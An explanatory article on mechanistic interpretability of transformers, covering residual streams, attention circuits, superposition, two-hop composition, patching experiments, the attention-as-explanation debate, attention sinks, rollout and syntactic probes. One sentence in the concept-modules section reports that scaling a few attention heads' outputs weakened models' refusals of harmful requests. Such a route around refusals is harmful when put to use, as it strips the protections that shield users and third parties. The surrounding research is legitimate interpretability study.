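# Can interpretability methods recover the compositional structure of a transformer's computation?

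## The parts of a transformer and the graph being sought

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes text as input and computes how likely each possible next word is. Anyone with access to a model's files can inspect every number in this computation, but there are billions of numbers and none are labelled, so seeing them is not enough to know why the model gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal parts.

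Such an explanation is often a dependency graph. Its nodes stand for concepts or for parts of the network, and an edge from A to B means that changing A changes B. Ideally the graph would also be compositional, meaning that the overall behaviour would follow from what the parts do and how they connect, and that the same parts could be reused in new combinations. Researchers don't yet know how much of this structure a trained transformer has, or how much of it current methods can recover.

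A common example in the field is naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Most people would first identify the state as Texas and then answer Austin, but it is not obvious whether a language model does the same.

### From tokens to a prediction

Software first splits the text into tokens, i.e. words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix W_E then assigns each token a vector, which has several hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only ever add, the stream at position i after the last layer is a plain sum:

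x_i(final) = W_E t_i + outputs of all attention heads at i + outputs of all MLPs at i

Here t_i is the token at position i, written as a list of zeros with a single 1. An unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

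Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and a later layer receives the results of earlier layers only through it. For anyone who wants to draw a graph, the additive form is a gift: one can split what a later layer receives into the contributions of each earlier part, even with many layers in between. (The split is not quite exact. Models rescale the stream ahead of each layer, a step known as layer normalisation, which Elhage and colleagues absorb into the neighbouring weights up to a variable factor.)

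Two kinds of layer alternate. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes information within one token position. It multiplies the residual vector by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

m(x) = W_out · GeLU(W_in · x)

The numbers between an MLP's two matrices are its neurons. GeLU pushes negative values towards zero and leaves large positive values almost unchanged. Because of this nonlinearity, one cannot multiply the two matrices together to find out what the MLP does.

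An attention layer moves information between positions. In the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model forms its prediction at the last position, "is". That position starts with no information about Dallas, so some attention head has to move that information there.

### How an attention head works

Each attention layer contains several heads that operate in parallel. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j. The score that links a destination position i to a source position j is the dot product of query and key:

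s_ij = q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

(Implementations also divide this score by a constant, which the formula leaves out.) A softmax over all positions up to and including i turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im), with m running from 1 to i

These weights are the attention pattern. The head then takes the weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position i:

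h_i = Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

Suppose a head at "is" gives "Dallas" a score of 3, "capital" a score of 1 and each of the other six words of the prompt a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1 for "Dallas", 2.7 for "capital" and 1 for each of the other words, which add up to 28.8. Dividing by this total gives "Dallas" a weight of about 0.70 and "capital" a weight of about 0.09.

Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices of a head affect its output only through two products. W_QᵀW_K forms the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V forms the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. Both products have low rank for their size. In a model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, they are 768 by 768 matrices of rank at most 64, so one head can transmit only a small part of what the stream contains at the source.

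The QK circuit explains why the weight of 0.70 is high. The head may respond to place names, to capitalised words or simply to the word before the current one. The OV circuit explains what information the head carries over, which might be "Dallas", "Texas" or only the fact that a proper noun stood there. The attention pattern alone does not show either. Holding the pattern fixed makes the head's output a linear function of the residual stream. This is convenient, and several methods use it, but it leaves the QK circuit out of the explanation.

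### Features and superposition

A transformer's architecture specifies its heads and MLPs, but researchers have to find the concepts it represents, such as Texas. Most of the field works on the assumption that a concept corresponds to a feature, which is a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs. If w_T is the direction for Texas and w_C the direction for "capital", the residual stream at some position might be 2.0·w_T + 1.5·w_C plus many other terms. A feature is hard to define precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three possible definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and did not commit to any of them.

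Features in language models seem rarely to have their own neurons, which makes the graph harder to find. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they do several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Neurons also far outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream they write to. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, 25 MLPs have already written to the stream, and each typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so there are 100 neurons for each dimension.

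Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were rarely active, it kept more of them, in directions that overlapped. Five directions spread evenly in a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one picks up 31 percent (the cosine of 72 degrees) of each neighbour's value. This interference does little harm as long as the neighbours are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small values. The data were synthetic, and the experiment does not show how much of the result carries over to large models.

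*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, in which a neuron responds to several features. Rotating a set of orthogonal features can make every neuron polysemantic even though no feature directions overlap. The survey therefore calls a representation superposed only if its feature directions overlap and a single decoder can recover each feature within a stated error. How well the features can be recovered depends on the decoder. For two sparse features in one dimension, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity can recover both almost perfectly, while the best linear decoder leaves half of the variance unexplained.

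### What can serve as a node

Tokens are the most obvious candidates for the graph's nodes, because people can read them and attention weights can serve as edge weights. But after a few layers, a token's position no longer represents only that token. The residual stream at the position of "Dallas" may hold information about Texas, the sentence as a whole or any earlier word.

Heads and layers have exact boundaries, so researchers can remove a head and know precisely what they removed. But these boundaries may not match meaningful steps of the computation. One head may carry out several steps, and a step may be spread over several layers.

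With features as nodes, a graph can contain concepts such as "Texas" or "capital", which is how most people imagine a graph of a model's reasoning. But researchers have to estimate the features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features, and a transcoder is a sparse stand-in for an entire MLP layer. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, builds its graphs on a replacement model that uses such stand-ins instead of the MLPs. The graphs describe the replacement model, and researchers have to check separately whether they also describe the original.

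The most recent proposal is to use pieces of the weight matrices as the nodes of the graph. Unlike activations, the weights are the same for every input, so a graph of weight components could in principle cover the whole network at once. But a piece of a matrix has no obvious meaning, and researchers have to work out which inputs it has an effect on.

### Two mechanisms with the same answers

A network can arrive at "Austin" in at least two ways. In the two-step mechanism, one part computes f(Dallas) = Texas and another computes g(Texas) = Austin. In the lookup table, the network stores each city's answer directly, such as h(Dallas) = Austin, h(Houston) = Austin and h(Oakland) = Sacramento, without computing the state. If both mechanisms contain the right entries, they give identical answers for every city in the training data, so testing the network on those cities cannot show which mechanism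 it uses.

For this one question, the two-step mechanism needs more entries than the table, so its size is no reason for training to favour it. With 1,000 cities, the table has 1,000 entries, while the two-step mechanism has 1,000 from city to state and another 50 from state to capital. The two-step mechanism is smaller only when there are more questions about states. With ten such questions (capital, governor, largest city etc.), the table grows to 10,000 entries and the two-step mechanism to 1,500.

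Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, work out the general case for questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", where both steps draw on the same store of facts. For N people and R relations, three mechanisms are possible in principle:

| Mechanism | Storage in bits | A two-step question absent from training gets a correct answer if |
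|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | N · R² · log N | never |
| Two copies of the facts, one in earlier and one in later layers | 2 · N · R · log N | training used the first fact as a first step and the second fact as a second step |
| One copy, applied twice | N · R · log N | training contained both facts in any position |

A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps probably cannot use the option that needs the least storage, which is to keep a single copy of the facts. Information passes through the layers once, so by the time the first answer is available, it is too late to use the layers that hold the facts again. Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers (250,000 to 15 million parameters) on invented people, and both the storage they measured and the questions the models could answer best fit the mechanism with two copies. They also got some very small models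 stuck memorising every two-step answer separately, although composition would have worked better. Lower storage needs are therefore a reason to expect composition, but they do not guarantee that a model will learn it.

Behaviour alone can give some evidence of whether a model combines facts, if the question was absent from training. Suppose a model learned that Waco is in Texas but never saw a question about the capital of Waco's state. It can answer that question only by combining facts. This test is of limited use for large language models, because outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. Even when they do, a wrong answer proves little, because the model may combine facts in general but lack the copy of a fact that this question requires.

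Telling the mechanisms apart reliably requires intervening on the computation. One way is ablation, which removes a component or replaces its output with a neutral value, such as its average over many inputs. If one ablates whatever represents Texas, the two-step mechanism can no longer produce the answer, but the lookup table still can.

Activation patching is more specific. A researcher runs the model on the prompt about Oakland and saves the activation that represents California. The researcher then runs the model on the prompt about Dallas, replaces the activation that represents Texas with the saved one, and runs the remaining layers. The two-step mechanism produces "Sacramento" because g receives California as its input, while the lookup table still produces "Austin".

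This only works if the patch carries the state but not the city. If a researcher replaces the entire residual stream above "Dallas" right after the embedding, the lookup table will also output "Sacramento", because its input is now Oakland. As a control, the researcher can patch from a prompt about Houston, which changes the city but keeps the state. Neither mechanism should change its answer.

Both mechanisms occur in practice. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave language models a range of two-step tasks, such as going from a landmark to its country to that country's capital. They decoded the residual stream at each layer with the model's own unembedding matrix (the logit lens) and checked whether the middle value appeared along the way. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the antonym of a word almost always appeared before its Spanish translation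 did. When the task was to get from a film to its director's birth year, the director did not appear, even when the year was correct. Across tasks, the presence of the middle value was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22), so a correct answer is weak evidence of which mechanism produced it.

When no middle value is visible, the model may still compute one. Johnston and colleagues also searched for it with probes (small classifiers trained to read a property from activations) and failed to find it in the same models whose storage and generalisation pointed to two steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick have a stronger case because they support their readings with interventions. The two mechanisms can also run side by side, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports for the Dallas prompt in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ablating Texas may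 then change little, because the other route still produces the answer.

### Dependence and three relations that resemble it

Replacing Texas with California tests for dependence, meaning whether changing A changes B. Diagrams of neural networks often use the same kind of arrow for something else.

B can be composed from A, meaning that A is one of B's parts. The phrase "the capital of Texas" has "capital" and "Texas" as parts, and a vector that is the sum of a capital direction and a Texas direction has those directions as parts in a comparable sense. Austin depends on Texas in the two-step mechanism but does not contain it.

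B can also be a special case of A, as Texas is a special case of "US state". A tree of concepts that places Texas under "US state" may accurately describe how the model arranges its vectors. But this does not imply that the model computes "US state" first and derives Texas from it, or that any later step uses the general concept.

Finally, A and B may just occur together. Texts about Dallas tend to mention Texas, so a model may well activate a Texas feature whenever Dallas comes up, even if it looks up its answer in a table. In that case, a probe would find Texas in the activations with high accuracy, but swapping it for California would not change the answer.

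Philosophers of language formulate the relation "composed from" exactly, in the principle of compositionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents together determine the meaning of the whole. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives a stricter version, in which the meaning depends on nothing else. The main argument for the principle is that people understand sentences they have never encountered, and that those who understand one sentence can usually understand others built from the same words. The principle may also apply outside language. Road signs, for example, reuse a red circle, a diagonal bar and various arrows, and each element contributes more or less the same meaning wherever it appears.

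Applying the principle to a network requires a set of parts, a structure that connects them and a meaning for each part. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) express this requirement in category theory in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They point out that labels attached to parts can be wrong if nobody checks what the parts compute, and that a description of behaviour that bypasses the parts leaves out how the model produces it. Grammar fixes the structure of a sentence, but much of a transformer's structure comes from attention patterns, which the model computes afresh for every input.

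### Four conditions for a recovered graph

Every node should have a meaning that one can state in words and check on new inputs, such as "active when the text concerns Texas." Meeting this standard is not enough, because a feature that matches its description well may play no role in the model's output. Shi and colleagues also cite a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

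Interventions in the original network must confirm the graph's edges. If the graph has an arrow from Texas to Austin, replacing Texas with California should change the answer to Sacramento without changing the node for "capital". Gauderis and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well. A lookup table that reproduces the outputs of a two-step model is behaviourally faithful, but it is the wrong explanation because it lacks the intermediate step. A test of either kind establishes faithfulness only for the range of inputs it covers.

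The graph should explain routing, that is, why information moves where it does. The prompt "Oakland is in California; the capital of the state containing Dallas is" mentions two cities, and much of the computation is selecting the right one. A graph with an arrow of weight 0.70 from "Dallas" to the last position shows the outcome of this selection. It doesn't show which property of the query matched which property of the key, or what would happen if the two cities traded places. To explain the selection, the graph has to include the QK circuit and the features that feed it.

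The same parts should recur and combine across inputs. The Texas node in the graph for Dallas should be the Texas node in the graph for Houston, and the step from state to capital should be the same for Texas and California. A question about the governor of the state containing Dallas should reuse the first half of the graph and replace the second. A thousand accurate graphs for a thousand prompts, with no parts in common, would be another lookup table. When a graph fails this condition, the method may have split one part into several or merged parts that should be separate. The network itself may also lack shared parts. If a model has memorised its answers city by city, a correct graph will show a separate arrow from each city to its answer, and a better method will not find a Texas node because there isn't one.

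## Attention weights as a measure of dependence

The oldest proposal is to use the attention pattern as the dependence graph, with tokens as nodes and the weight A_ij on the edge from token j to token i. Building this graph takes little extra computation because the model already computes the weights. But a large weight shows dependence only if changing token j would change what the model computes at i.

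### Heads that match grammatical relations

Early studies compared attention patterns with grammar. Linguists draw sentences as graphs in which each word depends on another. In "she ate the apple", "apple" depends on "ate" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "apple" as its determiner. Researchers looked for these links in BERT, an early transformer from Google that fills in missing words. Unlike models that predict the next word, BERT lets each position attend to the words on both sides.

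Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 heads of BERT's base version. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's guess at the related word, and compared the guesses with the grammatical annotations of a newspaper corpus. Their baseline was the best fixed offset, such as "always two words to the left". Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on BERT's large version, which has 384 heads. They used a different corpus and ignored the direction of each link. The accuracies, in percent, are those of the best head for each relation:

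| Relation | BERT base | Fixed offset | BERT large | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective and its noun | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverbial modifier | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

Some heads clearly track one relation. Where English word order is rigid, they do little better than the baseline, since an adjective, for example, usually comes right before its noun.

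No single head came close to recovering a whole parse. Clark and colleagues found that the best head got 34.5 percent of all links right, against 26.3 percent for always guessing the next word. For each head, Htut and colleagues also computed the tree with the greatest total attention weight that connects all the words in a sentence. Although they gave the algorithm the correct root of each sentence, the trees were only slightly better than a fixed right-branching tree.

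The heads contain more grammar jointly than singly. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the weights of all heads together, it got 61 percent of the links right. With word embeddings as additional input it reached 77 percent, while a classifier with the embeddings and the distances between words but no attention weights reached 58. However, the classifier learned from annotated parses how to assemble the tree, and BERT itself may never do so. (Probes that decode trees from activations raise the same question.)

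Attention weights that match grammar also do not establish dependence, because later steps may not use the link between an object and the verb it attends to. Clark and colleagues do not claim dependence. They wanted to know what BERT had learned, not why it made a particular prediction, and they mention studies in which other researchers removed many heads with little loss of performance.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

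BERT's input has a separator token after each passage of text. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to these separators, although two tokens out of 128 would get only about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. If attention weights measured dependence, much of BERT's computation would depend on a token with no content.

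Clark and colleagues calculated how much BERT's output would change if the attention weights on the separator token changed slightly. From layer 5 onwards the effect was very small, so the output apparently does not depend much on those weights. They suspected that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, worked out how a head can put a large weight on a token and still collect little from it. What position j adds to the head's output has the length (norm)

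‖A_ij · W_O W_V x_j‖ = A_ij · ‖W_O W_V x_j‖

and the attention pattern shows only the first factor. Suppose a head gives token a a weight of 0.9 and token b a weight of 0.1, and that their transformed vectors have norms of 0.1 and 5. Token a contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and token b contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The pattern makes a look nine times as important as b, but b adds more than five times as much to the residual stream.

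BERT's separator tokens behave like token a. Over 992 text samples from Wikipedia, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on a separator and the norm of its transformed vector, so the two factors largely cancel. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero (−0.06) for ordinary tokens. The study also found that common words have short vectors but do not get systematically lower weights, so an attention map overstates the contribution of words like "the". In a translation model, matching source words to translated words was more accurate with the norms than with the weights.

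This correction is still limited because a norm measures how much a token adds, not what later layers do with it. Two contributions of norm 0.5 can point in opposite directions and cancel, or a large contribution can lie in a direction that no later part uses. The norm also doesn't explain why the weight is 0.1. Explaining that requires breaking the score down into features of the query and the key.

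### Attention sinks

In models that predict the next token, the first token usually serves the same role as the separator. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues, who found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7 percent of the attention on average across all layers, and 83 percent in one layer. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's weights always sum to one, so the head must still assign them to some token even when none is useful.

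The first token is a convenient attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later position can attend to it, but it can attend to no other token, so its vector takes in nothing from the context. Heads differ in how much they use it. *Surgery* (2026) reports that in Llama 3 8B, the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink and the first head of layer 1 has a weak one.

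Models that process long streams of text break down if one drops the first few tokens from their memory, which is a reason not to delete these edges from the graph. The example with tokens a and b suggests why. Without a, the softmax gives all of its weight to b, so the weight on b rises from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution rises from 0.5 to 5. The head's output therefore depends heavily on the presence of a, although a itself adds almost nothing. The norm-based figure of 0.09 misses this dependence. The weight of 0.9 does reflect it, but not because the content of a matters, which is how people usually interpret a high weight.

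Attempts to move the sink out of the text have partly succeeded. The AI company MiniMax gave a model's heads a separate learned sink (*MiniMax Sparse Attention*, 2026). It absorbed much of the surplus attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink, and the company left the learned sink out of its final design. Researchers also disagree on whether sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites work that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, but also a recent analysis concluding that it holds global information that affects the output. Removing a sink from a graph therefore requires checking what it carries in that model.

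### Mixing across layers, and attention rollout

Even an exact measure of how much position j contributes to position i would not measure how much token j contributes, because each position also takes in information from other tokens. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector inside BERT. After one layer, a position's own token contributed a median of 30.6 percent, and this share fell with every later layer. The token was still usually the largest single contributor, and a trained classifier could often identify it from the vector.

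Attention rollout tries to trace the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention patterns of all heads in a layer into one matrix Ā and mix it with the identity matrix I, which stands for the part of the residual stream that stays in place:

Â = 0.5 · Ā + 0.5 · I

Rollout then multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. Each entry in the result sums the contributions of all paths from an input token to a later position, where a path's contribution is the product of its edge weights. Suppose that in the prompt "Oakland is in California; the capital of the state containing Dallas is", "California" attends to "Oakland" with a weight of 0.8 in the first layer, and the last word attends to "California" with a weight of 0.6 in the second. Halving these weights gives 0.4 and 0.3, so the path contributes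 0.12. Rollout therefore connects "Oakland" to the last word even if the last word never attends to "Oakland".

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that had to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". They replaced one input token at a time with a placeholder, measured how much the prediction changed, and compared these changes with the attention weights at the position that makes the prediction. In the first layer, where each position still mainly holds its own token, the raw weights had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the changes. The correlation was −0.11 in the third layer and 0.29 in the last, where rollout reached 0.71. A variant that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow did about as well. On a pretrained model for classifying film reviews, rollout had almost no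 advantage, with a correlation of 0.13 with a gradient-based measure of importance, compared with 0.09 for raw attention.

Rollout makes the strong assumptions that all heads count equally, that the residual connection always carries exactly half of the information, and that the MLPs do not matter. It also treats an attention weight as the proportion of information that a head moves, which the norms contradict. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout gives the same result whichever output one wants to explain. It therefore cannot separate the tokens that favour "Austin" from those that favour "Sacramento".

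Rollout is also harder to apply to models that predict the next token, because every position can attend to the early tokens. Abnar and Zuidema warned that this would bias rollout towards the beginning of the text and would need correction. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such models and tested how well it found the relevant passages for a question-answering task. Rollout reached an average precision of 23.1 percent, compared with 73.7 percent for the paper's own method, which manipulates attention and observes the effect on the output. Some recent users claim less for rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that words such as "influence" refer only to what the rollout matrices encode, not to what happens to the model's internal vectors.

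### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, two pairs of researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) assumed that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested both premises on an older kind of network, in which a recurrent part reads the text in both directions and a single attention layer then weights the resulting vectors.

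To test whether attention weights agree with each word's effect on the prediction, Jain and Wallace deleted one word at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. They compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking by attention weight, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average coefficient ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across datasets and classes. Attention agreed similarly poorly with a gradient-based measure (0.08 to 0.47), but this agreement rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the recurrent part of the model with one that processes each word separately. They therefore suspected that agreement was low because the recurrent part mixes information between words. The attention layer then weights vectors that may contain information from the whole text, while the attention map assigns each weight to a single word. They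 concede that many irrelevant words may lower the coefficient, though deletion and gradients generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights would produce different predictions by changing the weights directly and keeping the rest of the network fixed. In one negative film review, most of the attention was on "waste". Moving it to "was" left the prediction unchanged, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many texts, the paper found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as is mathematically possible but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. The main exception was detecting diabetes in medical records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention away from them did change the result.

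Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on agreement convincing but criticized the experiments with changed weights. They argued that attention weights cannot be replaced at will, because trained parameters compute them. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text and had not shown that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false. An average film review has 179 words and only two possible verdicts, so many sets of weights will lead to the same verdict.

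They also tested whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word equal weight. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records. When a model does just as well with equal weights, finding other weights that also work means little.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. The new models were about as accurate as the originals but had clearly different attention weights. To test how well each set of weights identified the words that matter, they used it as fixed weights in a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new model's weights. On one of the four datasets (anemia), the new model's weights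 did as well as the originals. The original weights thus usually contain information about which words matter, but Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that anyone who wants the one faithful account of a prediction should be wary of them.

Later work questioned the copycat test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that requiring a model to reproduce every prediction, including mistakes, limits how different its attention weights can be, and that very different weights may be another legitimate explanation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) could not produce different weights with the test on question answering and textual inference, so the original result may not extend beyond text classification.

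Both pairs accept that the attention weights poorly predicted the effect of deleting a word, and this is the strongest evidence against treating the weights as a dependency graph. Deleting a word directly tests whether the prediction depends on it. Replacing the weights while keeping the words the same instead tests whether the prediction depends on the weights.

These experiments used recurrent networks, but Brunner and colleagues proved a related result for transformers. If the third of three value vectors is the average of the first two, the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) give the same output. The value vectors in a BERT head have only 64 dimensions, so with more than 65 tokens, infinitely many attention patterns generally produce the same output. The objection about free-standing numbers applies here too, since the proof does not show that a trained head would ever compute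 the other patterns. Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the pattern that has no effect on the output. When they did this for BERT, the peak of attention on the separators in the middle layers disappeared, which fits the small norms that Kobayashi and colleagues measured.

More recently, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested instructions not to use a certain word. The model's average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when it went on to use the word and 0.012 when it obeyed. These averages don't help explain why the model sometimes disobeyed, though averaging over all heads can hide differences between individual heads.

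### Which heads a concept depends on

One can also ask which heads matter for a concept, whatever tokens they attend to. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, propose a method that works for any concept one can express as a vector v_c. The vector may be a feature from a sparse autoencoder, or the average activation on prompts with the concept minus the average on prompts without it. They run the model on a set of prompts that involve the concept and score head h in layer l by how closely its output a_lh points in the direction of v_c:

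score(l, h) = average over prompts p of cos(a_lh(p), v_c)

The three to ten heads with the highest scores form the concept's "module". Su and colleagues test a module by multiplying the outputs of its heads by a number s and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters has 208 heads, and the module for "French" consists of five, all in the later layers. Setting s = −1 for this module reduced the share of French answers to 3,188 French questions from 85.35 to 1.66 percent. Steering with the autoencoder feature lowered it to 3.98 percent at best. Reversing the "San Francisco" module had a less specific effect. The model named New York City and London when the prompt asked for cities in California, so its five heads affect more than one city. Intervening on a "reasoning" module raised the score of Llama 3.1 on school mathematics from 84.61 to 85.44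 percent and that of an older Gemma model from 54.36 to 56.71 percent. These gains are small, and the concept vector came from 100 questions of the same test (without the answers). The method also weakened models' refusals of harmful requests and suppressed single categories in an image classifier.

The results show that a few heads can strongly influence a concept, but not that the concept normally depends on them. Setting s to −1 reverses a head's output rather than removing it, so a head that wrote in the direction of "French" now writes against it. To test dependence, one would set s to 0 and compare the effect with that of switching off five other heads. The score is a cosine, which ignores length, so a head with a tiny output can rank high. A head may also rank low even though a later MLP uses information from it to produce the French word.

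Su and colleagues describe their approach as "neither causal nor involving edge discovery" and acknowledge that a module may contain too many heads or too few. Some of their results do suggest stable parts. For four concepts, the modules before and after Gemma's instruction training differed in a single head. But a list of heads without edges doesn't show whether the five "French" heads work in sequence or in parallel, or what makes them active for a French question and not for an English one. To turn the list into a graph, one would have to find which earlier parts of the model supply each head's queries, keys and values, and which later parts change when its output does.

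## Trees and concept hierarchies decoded from activations

Some methods compute an explicit tree or graph from the vectors in the residual stream. Depending on the method, an edge can connect two grammatically linked words, a phrase and the words in it, or a general concept and a special case of it. None of these relations is the same as dependence.

### Parse trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees in BERT and in ELMo, an older recurrent model. They measured the distance between two words in a tree by counting the links between them. In "she ate the apple", the distance from "she" to "ate" is 1, and the distance from "she" to "the" is 3, because the path runs through "ate" and "apple". The structural probe is a matrix B that should make distances between word vectors match these counts:

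d_B(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Here h_i is the vector of word i at some layer. Training on annotated sentences adjusts B to minimise the average gap between d_B and the distance in the tree. The same B is used for every sentence, and it keeps only some directions of activation space, which *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) calls the syntactic subspace.

The formula squares the distance because squared distances can match the distances in a tree exactly. Suppose each link in the tree is a step of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Getting from "she" to "the" takes three steps, so by Pythagoras the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of links between them. The ordinary distance is about 1.73.

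A standard algorithm, named in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021), turns the distances into a tree by connecting all the words with the links that have the smallest total distance. In the best layer of BERT-large, 82.5 percent of the links matched the annotation of a newspaper corpus. Linking each word to the next one got 48.9 percent right. A probe on word vectors that had passed through a recurrent network with random weights reached 59.8 percent, so a good part of the score requires no learned grammar.

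These links have no direction, because distances alone do not determine which of two linked words is the head (*Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, 2020). Hewitt and Manning therefore trained another matrix to make the squared length of a word's vector match its depth in the tree. The links also lack types. According to *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024), squared distances cannot represent the presence, type and direction of a link all at once. The graph for "she ate the apple" therefore connects "ate" to both "she" and "apple" without distinguishing subject from object. Researchers still use the method. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applies it to large language models, with a matrix B that reduces each word vector to 64 dimensions.

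### Control tasks

A probe, like the classifier that assembled parses from BERT's attention weights, may learn the task from its annotated examples and use little information from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so that "apple" might always have label 7 and "ate" label 31. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well has memorised which word goes with which label.

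Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. When they predicted parts of speech from ELMo's vectors, a linear probe and a small neural network both got about 97 percent right. On the random labels, the linear probe got about 71 percent and the neural network about 93. The linear probe's selectivity was thus about 26 points and the neural network's less than 5, a difference that accuracy on the real task alone would not have shown.

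The structural probe is linear, which limits how much it can memorise. But even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses what the probe finds. To choose between "is" and "are", a model needs to find the verb's subject, but much of the rest of the tree could be a by-product that no later layer uses.

### Tree projections

In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) ask, without training a probe, whether a transformer builds up a sentence the way a tree-shaped network would. In such a network, the vector for "the apple" depends only on those two words, and the vector for "ate the apple" depends on "ate" and the vector for "the apple". A transformer, by contrast, can let every word affect every other.

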